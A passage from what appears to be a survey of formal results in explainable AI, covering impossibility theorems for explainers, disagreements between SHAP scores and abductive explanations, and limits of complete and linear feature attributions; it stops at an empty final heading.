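Logic-based abduction normally uses a consistency condition to rule out impossible hypotheses. Abductive explanations (AXps) always meet this condition, because the instance being explained makes all the hypotheses true. AXps are therefore a special case of logic-based abduction, without the uncertainty that people usually associate with the word "abduction".

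## Proofs that some requirements exclude each other

Besides a guarantee or a possible change, people may want an explainer to explain every instance, name no unnecessary features, and never give reasons for one decision that fit the opposite decision equally well. Each demand is reasonable, but researchers have proved that no explainer can meet some combinations of them, however long it runs. Most of the proofs use a very small model on which the demands contradict each other.

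### Reasons for a whole class

Amgoud and Ben-Naim study explainers that take only the model as input and return reasons for a class, where a reason is a set of feature values. Two of their ten axioms, coreness and exhaustivity, conflict. Coreness allows reasons to contain only core values, which are values that every input in the class has. Exhaustivity requires every relevant value to appear in some reason. A value is relevant if, for at least one input in the class, changing that value alone changes the class.

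Darwiche and Hirth's first college shows the conflict. It requires the entrance exam and at least one of three other conditions, including a high grade average. A high average is relevant to admission because the college would reject some applicants without it, but it is not core because the college also admits people with low averages. Exhaustivity therefore requires a reason that mentions the average, while coreness forbids any such reason.

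Giving up coreness allows sufficient reasons, which guarantee the class. The minimal sufficient reasons for admission combine passing the exam with any one of the other three conditions. Giving up exhaustivity allows necessary reasons, which consist of values the class requires. The only necessary reason for admission is passing the exam, which does not guarantee admission.

Rejection has no core values, because some rejected applicants failed the exam, others passed it, and they have nothing else in common. An explainer restricted to core values must therefore return either no reason or an empty one for rejection, the decision applicants are most likely to ask about. This second incompatibility is between coreness, success (every question gets at least one reason) and the requirement that no reason be empty.

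### Explanations drawn from a sample

Checking a guarantee over the whole feature space can take too long, so explainers such as LIME and Anchor query the model on a sample of inputs instead. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, count an explanation as valid if no input in the sample contradicts it. They prove that four requirements are incompatible in this setting:

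- Feasibility: an explanation contains only values that the instance has.
- Success: every instance in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: removing any value from an explanation would make it invalid on the sample.
- Coherence: explanations of different classes never fit the same input.

Explanations that are valid over the whole feature space are always coherent. If explanations that guarantee two different classes both applied to some input, the model would have to put that input in both classes. Explanations that are valid only over a sample can contradict each other, because the sample may not include an input to which both apply.

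The proof uses a sample of three inputs, which could be loan applicants. The lender offers a small loan to an applicant with a guarantor but no permanent job, offers a large loan to one with a permanent job but no guarantor, and refuses one with neither. On this sample, having a guarantor is the only irreducible explanation for the small loan, and having a permanent job is the only one for the large loan. Both explanations apply to an applicant with a guarantor and a permanent job, but they imply different loans.

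Irreducible explanations can also change as the sample grows. Suppose that a model with two yes-or-no features assigns (0, 0) to class 0 and (0, 1) to class 1. If the sample contains only these inputs, the explanation for (0, 0) is x₂ = 0. Adding (1, 0), which belongs to class 1, makes that explanation invalid, and the new one is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 together. Amgoud and colleagues prove that explainers with feasible, valid and irreducible explanations for every instance can rule out neither the loss of old explanations nor the appearance of new ones as the sample grows.

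They recommend giving up irreducibility. They reason that legislators want people to have explanations, which favours success, and that explanations should not be wrong, which favours coherence. The simplest coherent explainer returns the whole instance, which is useless as an explanation. Two better options are the irrefutable explainer, which keeps every valid explanation that conflicts with no other valid explanation, and the surrogate explainer, which fits a simpler model to the sample and explains that model over the whole feature space.

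Their example is a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and 7 classes.

| Explainer | Why the antelope is a mammal | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | It gives milk | No |
| Irrefutable | A list of 14 feature values | Yes |
| Surrogate (a decision tree) | It gives milk | Yes |

The irreducible explanation for the crow is that it has feathers. This conflicts with the antelope's explanation, that it gives milk, because an animal could have feathers and give milk, although none in the dataset does. The decision tree avoids the conflict by explaining the crow as an animal that has feathers and gives no milk. The tree's explanations are short, but they are guaranteed to hold only for the tree, which may disagree with the original model on any animal outside the sample.

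Explanations can be coherent with one another and still be wrong about the model. In the two-input sample above, x₂ = 0 is irrefutable because it conflicts with no other valid explanation, but the model puts (1, 0), which satisfies x₂ = 0, in the other class.

### Nine axioms for counterfactuals

Amgoud and Cooper similarly analyze explanations of how a decision could have been different. Some of these explanations list values the instance would need to lose, and others list values it would need to gain. Amgoud and Cooper's nine axioms cover both kinds.

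| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every instance gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Instances of the same class get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the instance has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that are core to the instance's class |
| Sceptical validity | Changing exactly the named values of the instance always changes its class, whatever the new values are |
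| Novelty | An explanation contains no values that the instance has |
| Strong validity | Every input with the named values is in a different class from the instance |
| Weak validity | Giving the instance the named values changes its class |

They prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible, and that every other combination is possible unless it includes an axiom but leaves out one that follows from it. All seven include success, which requires that everyone get an answer, because an explainer that never returns anything trivially satisfies the other eight axioms.

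Some of the conflicts follow almost directly from the definitions. Success, non-triviality and coreness cannot all hold because a class may have no core values, as with the college's rejections. Success, non-triviality, feasibility and novelty cannot all hold either, since a non-empty set cannot consist entirely of the instance's values and also contain none of them. Success and feasibility exclude weak validity because giving an instance values it already has changes nothing.

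Equivalence causes two more conflicts. The first arises because two instances of the same class may have no values in common, so no non-empty explanation can be part of both. The second arises if explanations must instead use values that are new to the instance. If a model with two yes-or-no features puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the same class, every possible value belongs to one of the two instances, so no value is new to both.

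The proofs of the last two conflicts use a model with two features, one with two possible values and one with three. The model could describe a lender that approves only applicants who have a job and ask for a medium-term loan, rather than a short or long one.

- Success, feasibility and sceptical validity: an applicant with a job asks for a short loan, and the lender refuses. Changing the term to medium would reverse the decision, but changing it to long would not. Losing the job would not help either, with or without a change of term. No part of the application is such that every change to it leads to approval.
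- Success, novelty and strong validity: an applicant without a job asks for a medium-term loan. Only a job and a medium term together guarantee approval, but the applicant has already chosen the medium term, so the combination is not entirely new.

### The five types that remain

The compatible axioms yield five types of counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with a model that decides where to take a friend. The model chooses the beach in hot weather. It chooses the mountain if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. In the table, "today" is mild and the friend likes climbing, so the model chooses the mountain.

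| Type | Defining axioms | Example | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, non-triviality | If it is not hot, the choice is never the beach | No |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, sceptical validity | At any other temperature, today's choice would not be the mountain | No |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong validity | If it is mild and the friend likes reading, the choice is never the mountain | Yes |
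| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, strong validity | If the friend liked reading, the choice would not be the mountain at any temperature | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, weak validity | If the friend liked skiing, today's choice would not be the mountain | Yes |

The final example depends on the weather staying mild, because a friend who likes skiing does go to the mountain when it is freezing. Nearly all existing counterfactual explainers return credulous sufficient reasons. They search for the closest input in another class and differ mainly in how they measure distance.

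Alice's refusal shows how much the types differ. She has no necessary reason of either type, because no value is common to all refused applicants and a change to any of her values may be too small to help. "An income of 35 thousand" is a credulous sufficient reason, since it would be enough with her present debt. "An income of 35 thousand and a debt of 10 thousand" is a global sufficient reason and matches her conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It is not a sceptical one, because she already has that debt.

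Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best. For a day at the beach, the single necessary reason "hot" covers what eight global sufficient reasons express, and research in cognitive science suggests that people prefer short explanations. Contrastive explanations guarantee only that some change to the features would alter the outcome, and Amgoud and Cooper consider them "of no use to a human user" when features have more than two values. That seems too strong, because Alice can at least learn from her contrastive explanation, {income}, that paying off her debt would not be enough.

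### Scores that cannot hold all the information

Saliency maps give one score to each input feature, such as a pixel. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that these scores cannot, in general, meet two requirements at once for ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many regions of the feature space. The first requirement, which the paper calls weak dependence, is that the scores depend only on which region the input is in. The second is a broad form of completeness, which requires the scores to account fully for the output.

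No saliency map can always have both properties, because a linear function of n features has n slopes and a constant (a "bias"), while a saliency map has only n scores. Leaving out the bias matters little for a single linear model, but a network has a bias for every neuron. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore proposed full-gradients, a larger explanation that includes the biases and has both properties.

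Later papers sometimes group this result with a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and co-authors about scores that are complete and linear, but that theorem concerns how useful such scores are. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since Integrated Gradients has both.

### Rankings when features are correlated

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, measured for example by the average size of their SHAP scores. They consider three properties:

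- Faithful: if feature j has a higher score than feature k in the model, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Total: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

Their main assumption is the Rashomon property, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It holds if, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which j scores higher and another in which k does.

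A total ranking must put one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the model in which k scores higher, but a faithful ranking must put k first for that model. A ranking therefore cannot be total, stable and faithful at once.

The proof has been checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. It assumes only the Rashomon property, so the result applies wherever that property holds. The property holds when two features play the same role in the data and the type of model treats them interchangeably, because swapping the features in a trained model then gives an equally accurate model with their scores exchanged.

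Correlation between two features is not enough to make their ranking unstable. In real data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found no instability because age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Instability also requires some randomness or new data in training. When random sampling of rows and features was switched off, 50 models trained with different seeds gave identical rankings.

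### Bounds that need more assumptions

The paper also estimates how unequal the scores of two interchangeable features can become. These estimates concern gradient boosting, which trains many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Whichever feature the first tree uses takes most of the information that the two features share, which leaves less for the other to add. If ρ is the correlation, the predicted ratio of their scores is

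1 / (1 − ρ²).

The derivation assumes specific formulas for how often the trees use each feature, and assumes that a feature's score is proportional to this count. Caraker and colleagues compared the predicted ratio of uses with the ratio in trained models.

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
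| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

The formula works for one-split trees at moderate correlation, but at a correlation of 0.95 it overestimates the ratio about fivefold. An adjusted formula with a fitted constant does better for one-split trees, and the paper advises reading all the quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Lean also verified the original formula, but only as a consequence of the assumptions. The impossibility theorem does not depend on these formulas or bounds.

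### How often rankings change

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The proportion was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

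A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, so the figure does not mean that most rankings, or most positions in a ranking, are unreliable. Larger datasets have more pairs, which partly explains their higher figure. The datasets come mainly from a benchmark collection, and the survey used only one kind of model. Repeating the survey on eight datasets with three different settings gave between 50% and 75%.

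The paper describes 68% as a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. It puts the probability of detecting one at about 60% in one passage and 32% in another. But a fairly stable pair can also look unstable by chance. If 5% of all possible models reverse a pair's order, the probability that at least 3 of 20 do so is about 1 in 13, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily count as unstable. The survey shows that seed-dependent rankings are common, but 68% could be too high or too low.

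### Choosing what to give up

A ranking computed from one model is faithful and total but may change when someone retrains the model. A fixed ranking, such as alphabetical order, is stable and total, but for two interchangeable features it will be wrong for about half the models. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many models and reporting ties, which gives up totality. Their method, DASH, typically uses 25 models. Averages are almost never exactly equal, so a statistical test is needed to identify ties. For one pair of nearly identical features in Taiwanese credit-card data, the flip rate was still 16% with 25 models.

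Whether to explain one model or average over several depends on who needs the explanation. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, the main reason for refusal depended, for 43% of the refused applicants, on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging over the models made the reasons stable. But a refused applicant may want to know why the lender's actual model refused them, and the average includes 24 models that had no part in the decision. The average is more useful to a medical researcher looking for measurements that predict a disease, because other researchers may not be able to replicate a ranking that depends on the random seed.

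Authors often combine an impossibility theorem with their own preference about what to sacrifice. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. The proof assumes only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and shows that no short explanation can meet the other conditions. The paper concludes that complete faithfulness must be given up. The theorem is equally compatible with using a simpler, less accurate model, which a bank might reject but an applicant it turned down might prefer.

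## Counterexamples: where SHAP scores and logical relevance disagree

SHAP scores and abductive explanations can each satisfy their own requirements and still conflict about which features matter to a prediction. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began publishing examples in 2023, and in 2024 they made the case to a general computing audience in *Communications of the ACM*. They argue that even exact SHAP scores can mislead people about feature importance. They call scores misleading when a relevant feature (one that occurs in some abductive explanation) gets a score of zero, or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

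### Zero for the features that matter

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree returns 1 whenever the first two features are both 1. Otherwise it returns other numbers, which also depend on the last two features. The only AXp for the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) is therefore {1, 2}. With all inputs equally likely, the SHAP scores of the four features are 0, 0, −0.042 and −0.208. The two irrelevant features thus account for the whole difference between the prediction and the average output, even though the first two guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva et al. chose some of the tree's other outputs to make the first two scores zero. In the two-feature model used earlier, x₁ also scores 0 although it alone guarantees the output, while x₂ scores 1/4.

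That model belongs to a family in which the irrelevant feature's score can be any size. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it is 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), the score of x₁ is 0 and the score of x₂ is α. Raising α from 1/4 to 100 therefore raises the score of x₂ from 1/4 to 100, although the output stays 1 for every input with x₁ = 1.

Some of the early examples treat class labels as numbers, and one objection is that an average of "class 0" and "class 7" is meaningless. Létoffé and colleagues respond with models that predict quantities, including one whose output changes continuously and at a bounded rate. The definition of relevance then needs a tolerance for how much the output can change before it counts as a different prediction. With a small tolerance, the feature that determines the output again gets a SHAP score of zero.

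### How often the two disagree

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features.

| Disagreement | Functions with at least one such instance |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% |
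| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score while a relevant one has zero | 4.0% |

A function counts if the problem occurs in even one of its 16 possible instances. The rates per instance are much lower. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of instances. In at most 0.5% of instances, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score while a relevant one has a score of zero.

Most of these functions are also arbitrary, and no one would train a model to compute them. In models trained on six small public datasets, Huang and Marques-Silva found no relevant feature with a SHAP score of zero. But SHAP scores still ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 3% to 59% of instances, depending on the dataset. For one dataset, at least two of the three top-ranked features were irrelevant in 26% of instances.

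A second paper by Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proves that all these disagreements occur in functions with arbitrarily many features. Its lower bounds on the number of such functions grow very quickly with the number of features, but approach zero as a fraction of all functions with that many features. The proofs therefore show that the disagreements don't disappear in larger models, but not how often they arise there.

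The SHAP software usually approximates the scores, which adds a separate source of error. Its feature ranking matched the ranking by exact scores in only 3.5% of 3,200 instances from the six datasets.

### The case for SHAP

One of the functions in the second paper could describe a lender that requires a job and a guarantor from new customers, but only a job from existing ones. The lender refuses an existing customer who has neither a job nor a guarantor. The only AXp is the lack of a job, so being an existing customer is irrelevant, yet it has a SHAP score of 0.083. This score makes sense given what SHAP measures. If all combinations are equally likely, the lender approves 3/8 of all applicants but 1/2 of existing customers. Learning that someone is an existing customer makes approval more likely, unless one also knows that they have no job.

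The score breaks no axiom, because the dummy axiom requires a zero only for features that add nothing to any coalition, and customer status adds to several. SHAP scores measure how the expected output changes as feature values become known, so they depend on how the model treats other applicants, while an AXp concerns only this applicant's result.

The same defence applies to an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. Suppose an alarm sounds if the system is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors has failed. With the system on and all three sensors working, the alarm is silent. The working sensors guarantee silence whether or not the system is on, so the switch is irrelevant. The SHAP scores are −0.12 for each sensor and 0.17 for the switch. The alarm sounds for 3 of the 16 possible inputs, all with the system on, so learning that the system is on doubles the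 expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. The signs of the scores show that the switch made an alarm more likely and the sensors made it less likely. But someone who ranks the features by the absolute size of their scores, as the critics do, would take the switch to be the main reason for the silence.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the argument from signs and reject it, because an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. Much of the dispute is about what that phrase means. The claim holds for SHAP if the phrase refers to features that never influence the model's output, but not if it refers to features that cannot affect this particular prediction.

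He and Shaposhnik (2025), quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, defend SHAP by pointing out that researchers have used it extensively and that it has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity is no substitute for rigour, and think that the most significant conclusions based on SHAP should be reassessed. They are right that wide use does not show that people interpret the scores correctly. But the counterexamples cast doubt only on conclusions that rely on a score as evidence of what guarantees a prediction or could reverse it.

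### What a score of zero means

SHAP is harder to defend when a relevant feature scores zero. Suppose a bank has one check for people who apply in a branch and another for people who apply online, and approves anyone who passes the check for their own route. Now suppose an online applicant would pass both checks. Applying online is relevant because, together with passing the online check, it guarantees approval, but its SHAP score is zero. If we know only that the applicant passes the online check, learning that they applied online raises the expected output by 1/4. If we know only that they pass the branch check, learning this lowers the expected output by 1/4. If we know neither result or both, it makes no difference, so the average is zero.

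Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that the dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that contributes nothing, but a score of zero does not prove that a feature contributes nothing. What it means to contribute nothing also depends on the value function.

| Value of a set of features | What guarantees a feature a score of zero |
|---|---|
| Expected output after observing them | Observing the feature never changes the expected output, whatever else one has observed |
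| Expected output after intervening to set them | Setting the feature never changes the expected output, whatever else one has set |
| Output with these features at the instance's values and the rest at a baseline | Switching the feature from its baseline value never changes the output |
| Accuracy of the best prediction from them | The feature never improves the prediction, whatever other features are available |

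When the value is an output or an expected output, positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they do for the online applicant. Raskutti and colleagues do not claim that exact cancellation is common in practice. Cancellation cannot happen when the value is the accuracy of the best possible prediction, because extra information never makes that prediction worse.

Shapley values computed from accuracy have the opposite problem, since a redundant feature can have a positive score. Suppose that education affects occupation, occupation affects income, and only income affects whether a borrower repays. Education adds nothing once income is known, but it helps a predictor that has neither income nor occupation, so its Shapley value is positive. Showing that a model ignores a feature, or that the feature adds nothing to the other data, therefore requires checking the feature's individual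 contributions to different sets of features as well as their average, the Shapley value.

### Changing the value function

Having blamed Shapley values in general in 2023, the critics later concluded that the fault was in the value function. Marques-Silva and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but define

v(S) = 1 if S is a weak AXp, and 0 otherwise.

The idea comes from a 1954 method by Shapley and Martin Shubik for measuring power in a committee, which gives a coalition a value of 1 if it has enough votes to win. If features are added one at a time in random order, a feature's corrected score is the probability that the set first guarantees the prediction when that feature is added.

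In the two-feature model, {1} and {1, 2} guarantee the prediction, while {2} and the empty set do not. The corrected scores are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1,

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.

For the four-feature tree, they are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. For the online applicant, they are 2/3 for passing the online check, 1/6 for applying online and 1/6 for passing the branch check.

A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. If a set of features guarantees the prediction, adding another feature preserves that guarantee, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel. If a feature belongs to an AXp, adding it to the rest of that AXp creates a guarantee, which gives the feature a positive score. If it belongs to no AXp, adding it never creates a guarantee, so its score is zero.

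The corrected scores also stay the same if someone renumbers the classes, but they lose information about the size of each feature's effect. Alice's scores become 1 for income and 0 for debt, although she loses a point for every thousand she owes.

Corrected scores can also be harder to compute than SHAP scores. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in 2023 that an algorithm can compute exact SHAP scores quickly for a class of logical circuits that includes decision trees, but that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for that class. Since a corrected score shows whether a feature is relevant, no algorithm can compute corrected scores quickly for all such circuits unless P = NP.

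### Testing the corrected scores against SHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues built a tool, nuSHAP, that approximates the corrected scores to make them practical. It averages contributions over random feature orders and, like the sample-based explainers in the previous section, checks guarantees only on a sample of inputs. For a fair comparison, nuSHAP used the inputs that the SHAP software had sampled.

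A comparison of the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP used 50 instances from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 images of handwritten digits. The measure of agreement covers the top five features and gives the most weight to the highest ranks. Average agreement was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and 0.70 on one small logical dataset, but only 0.37 on census data, 0.05 on insurance data and 0.00 on the digits. Using the absolute values of the SHAP scores changed most of these averages only slightly. nuSHAP was slower on the smallest datasets but took 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for SHAP.

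The agreement measure cannot reach 1, though the paper treats it as surprising that no score did. The measure's weights for the top five places are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so even identical rankings score only about 0.97. For the iris data, which have only four features, the maximum is 0.94. The highest observed values equalled these limits on three datasets, so the tools' rankings probably matched completely in some cases.

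The low averages show that the two tools often pick different features, but not which choice is better. The paper describes nuSHAP as guaranteed not to mislead, but that follows from defining "misleading" as disagreement with relevance. The guarantee also covers only the sample, which is a serious limitation for images. A few pixel values may exclude every sampled picture of another digit, so those pixels can look sufficient when they are not.

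### Scores that count explanations

Another approach starts from the complete list of AXps and scores each feature by how it occurs in them. Huang and Marques-Silva suggested this in 2023, with more weight for smaller explanations. Biradar, Izza and colleagues, in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, developed three versions in 2024:

- The Holler-Packel index is the number of AXps that contain the feature.
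- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but an AXp with k features adds only 1/k.
- The responsibility index is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest AXp that contains the feature.

Formal feature attribution, which another group proposed independently, is the Holler-Packel index divided by the total number of AXps.

Two earlier examples show the differences. One is the applicant with a job, a guarantor and a house, whose AXps are {job, guarantor} and {house}. The other is Greg, whose college admitted him because he passed the exam and had either applied before or had work experience.

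| Score | Job, guarantor, house | Exam, earlier application, work experience |
|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Formal feature attribution | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Corrected SHAP | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their indices is the only one that satisfies its list of axioms. All three lists include symmetry and a null-feature axiom, which gives zero to every feature that occurs in no AXp. The null-feature axiom is stronger than Shapley's dummy axiom, so SHAP can violate it, as they state, and still satisfy Shapley's axioms. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy a monotonicity axiom, under which a feature's score must not fall if the feature keeps all its AXps and gains others, and must not change if its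 AXps stay the same. The lists for these two indices differ only in what the scores must add up to, which for Deegan-Packel is the number of AXps.

Scores that satisfy these three axioms cannot always add up to 1. Suppose a house is the only thing that guarantees a loan, so the house must score 1. The lender then starts approving anyone with large savings as well, and the applicant has those too. The house still has the same single AXp, so it must still score 1. By symmetry the savings also score 1, which makes the total 2. Corrected SHAP scores always add up to 1, so they violate an axiom, namely monotonicity. Here they give each feature 1/2, so the house's score falls from 1 even though the house still guarantees the loan.

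Marques-Silva and colleagues object that indices of this kind are not Shapley values and can give unsatisfactory results. The first is hardly a fault in itself, but the table supports the second. The responsibility index does not distinguish the exam, which Greg needed, from two qualifications that could replace each other. The Holler-Packel index gives the house no more credit than the job, although the house is enough by itself. Biradar and her co-authors had used a similar case to argue that a feature sufficient by itself is more important than one that is not.

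Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing the shares is #P-hard, even when all the CXps are given and each has only two features. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems with no known fast solution. If the features are points and each CXp is a line between two of them, the AXps are the minimal sets of points that touch every line, and counting such sets is already hard. Yu and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that can stop at any time and estimate the shares from the AXps it has found so far.

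Biradar and colleagues also tested their indices on models designed to mislead explanation methods. LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on artificial ones. In one experiment with criminal-justice data, the model decided by race for nearly all real defendants and used two meaningless features for inputs that looked artificial. SHAP ranked race first for 42% of the defendants tested, the Holler-Packel index for 87%, and the responsibility index for 95%. But the responsibility index also ranked each meaningless feature first, or tied for first, for about 60% of the defendants.

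## Proof that complete and linear scores can be uninformative

People often read a feature's score as a hint about what would happen if the feature changed. An applicant whose income has a large negative score may conclude that a small raise would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proved that such inferences can be no more reliable than guesses when the scores are complete and linear, as in SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

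### Two banks and one score

Alice's debt is fixed at 10 thousand dollars, so income is the only feature. At her own bank, A, each thousand dollars of income adds two points. At bank B, each thousand subtracts one point up to an income of 25 thousand and adds three points above that.

| Income (thousands) | Points at bank A | Points at bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 20 (Alice) | 30 | 30 |
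| 25 | 40 | 25 |
| 40 (baseline) | 70 | 70 |

Completeness requires the scores to add up to Alice's points minus the baseline's, which is 30 − 70 = −40 at both banks. Income is the only feature, so every complete method gives it a score of −40. But a raise of 5 thousand would gain Alice 10 points at bank A and lose her 5 at bank B. Someone who knows the score, her points and the baseline's points still cannot tell whether the raise would help or hurt her.

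### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know whether the model behaves one way or another near the instance, for example whether a raise of up to 5 thousand would help Alice. A test is any rule that reads the scores and answers "yes" or "no", possibly with some randomness. Two numbers measure its quality:

- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "yes" among all the models for which "yes" is correct.
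- Specificity is the lowest probability of a "no" among all the models for which "no" is correct.

(This sensitivity is a term from statistics and has nothing to do with the axiom of the same name.) A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. A coin that lands on "yes" with probability p, whatever the model, has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p. The theorem states that no test can do better with complete and linear scores:

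specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Suppose a test answers "yes" with probability q when given a score of −40. The correct answer is "yes" for Bank A, so the test's sensitivity is at most q, and "no" for Bank B, so its specificity is at most 1 − q. The sum of sensitivity and specificity is therefore at most 1.

To extend this to several features, the theorem uses linearity, but in an unusual sense. Elsewhere linearity concerns weighted sums of whole models. Here it is a rule for additive models, which have the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ): each feature must get the score it would get if its own part were the entire model. Together with completeness, this fixes the scores of every additive model:

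φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[ fⱼ(Xⱼ) ],

where Xⱼ is the feature's value in a random draw from the baseline distribution. Only the first term depends on the model's output at the instance. Given two additive models that behave differently near the instance, one can change each fⱼ far from the instance until the second term makes the scores match. The behaviour near the instance stays as it was, so the models still require different answers.

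The usual axioms imply this rule, since linearity over sums splits the model into its parts and the dummy axiom gives feature j a score of zero for the parts that ignore it. Conditional SHAP scores can violate the rule when features depend on each other. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, f = y², feature x receives half the credit even though f ignores it. Conditional SHAP satisfies the rule, and the theorem applies, when there is only one feature or the features are independent.

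### The two assumptions

The theorem assumes that the user cannot rule out fairly flexible models. Sums of piecewise linear functions such as bank B's are flexible enough, and ReLU networks can compute them. If Alice knew that her bank used a straight line, she could divide −40 by the 20 thousand difference between her income and the baseline's to learn that each extra thousand was worth two points.

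The other assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. If the baseline were an applicant who earns 22 thousand, Alice's score would be −4 at bank A and 2 at bank B, and the sign would show which way her points would move. Baselines such as an average applicant, a black image or a random draw from the training data usually lie much further away.

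### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of scores. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better outcome, as in Alice's question. The test is then whether moving a feature in a given direction, within a given distance, improves the output.

The other is the search for spurious features, which a model uses although they have no real connection with the outcome. The test is whether the output responds to the feature near the instance. Suppose a third bank gives 30 points to everyone who earns between 15 and 25 thousand, and 70 points at 40 thousand. Alice's income again scores −40, although small changes to it have no effect. Suppose a fourth bank gives two points per thousand around her income but only 30 points to the baseline applicant, so her income scores zero.

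One objection to the second application is that an auditor who suspects that a model uses postcodes may want to know whether it uses them anywhere, not only near one applicant. If a score compares the instance with a single baseline, a nonzero value shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, because a feature that the model ignores must score zero, but a value of zero leaves the question open.

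Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a related result that does not depend on completeness or linearity. In general, no single attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust, meaning that small changes in the instance cause only small changes in the scores. An example with one feature shows why. Suppose that a lender approves amounts up to 1 and from 3 upwards, and that applicants can change their amount by at most 1. An applicant at 1.9 must decrease the amount and one at 2.1 must increase it, so the score must be negative for the first and positive for the second. If the score changes gradually, it must be zero somewhere between them. An applicant at that point gets no direction from the score, even though they could also get approved by changing their amount. Fokkema and colleagues suggest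 returning several attributions at once, one for each way to achieve recourse.

### How often the sign is wrong

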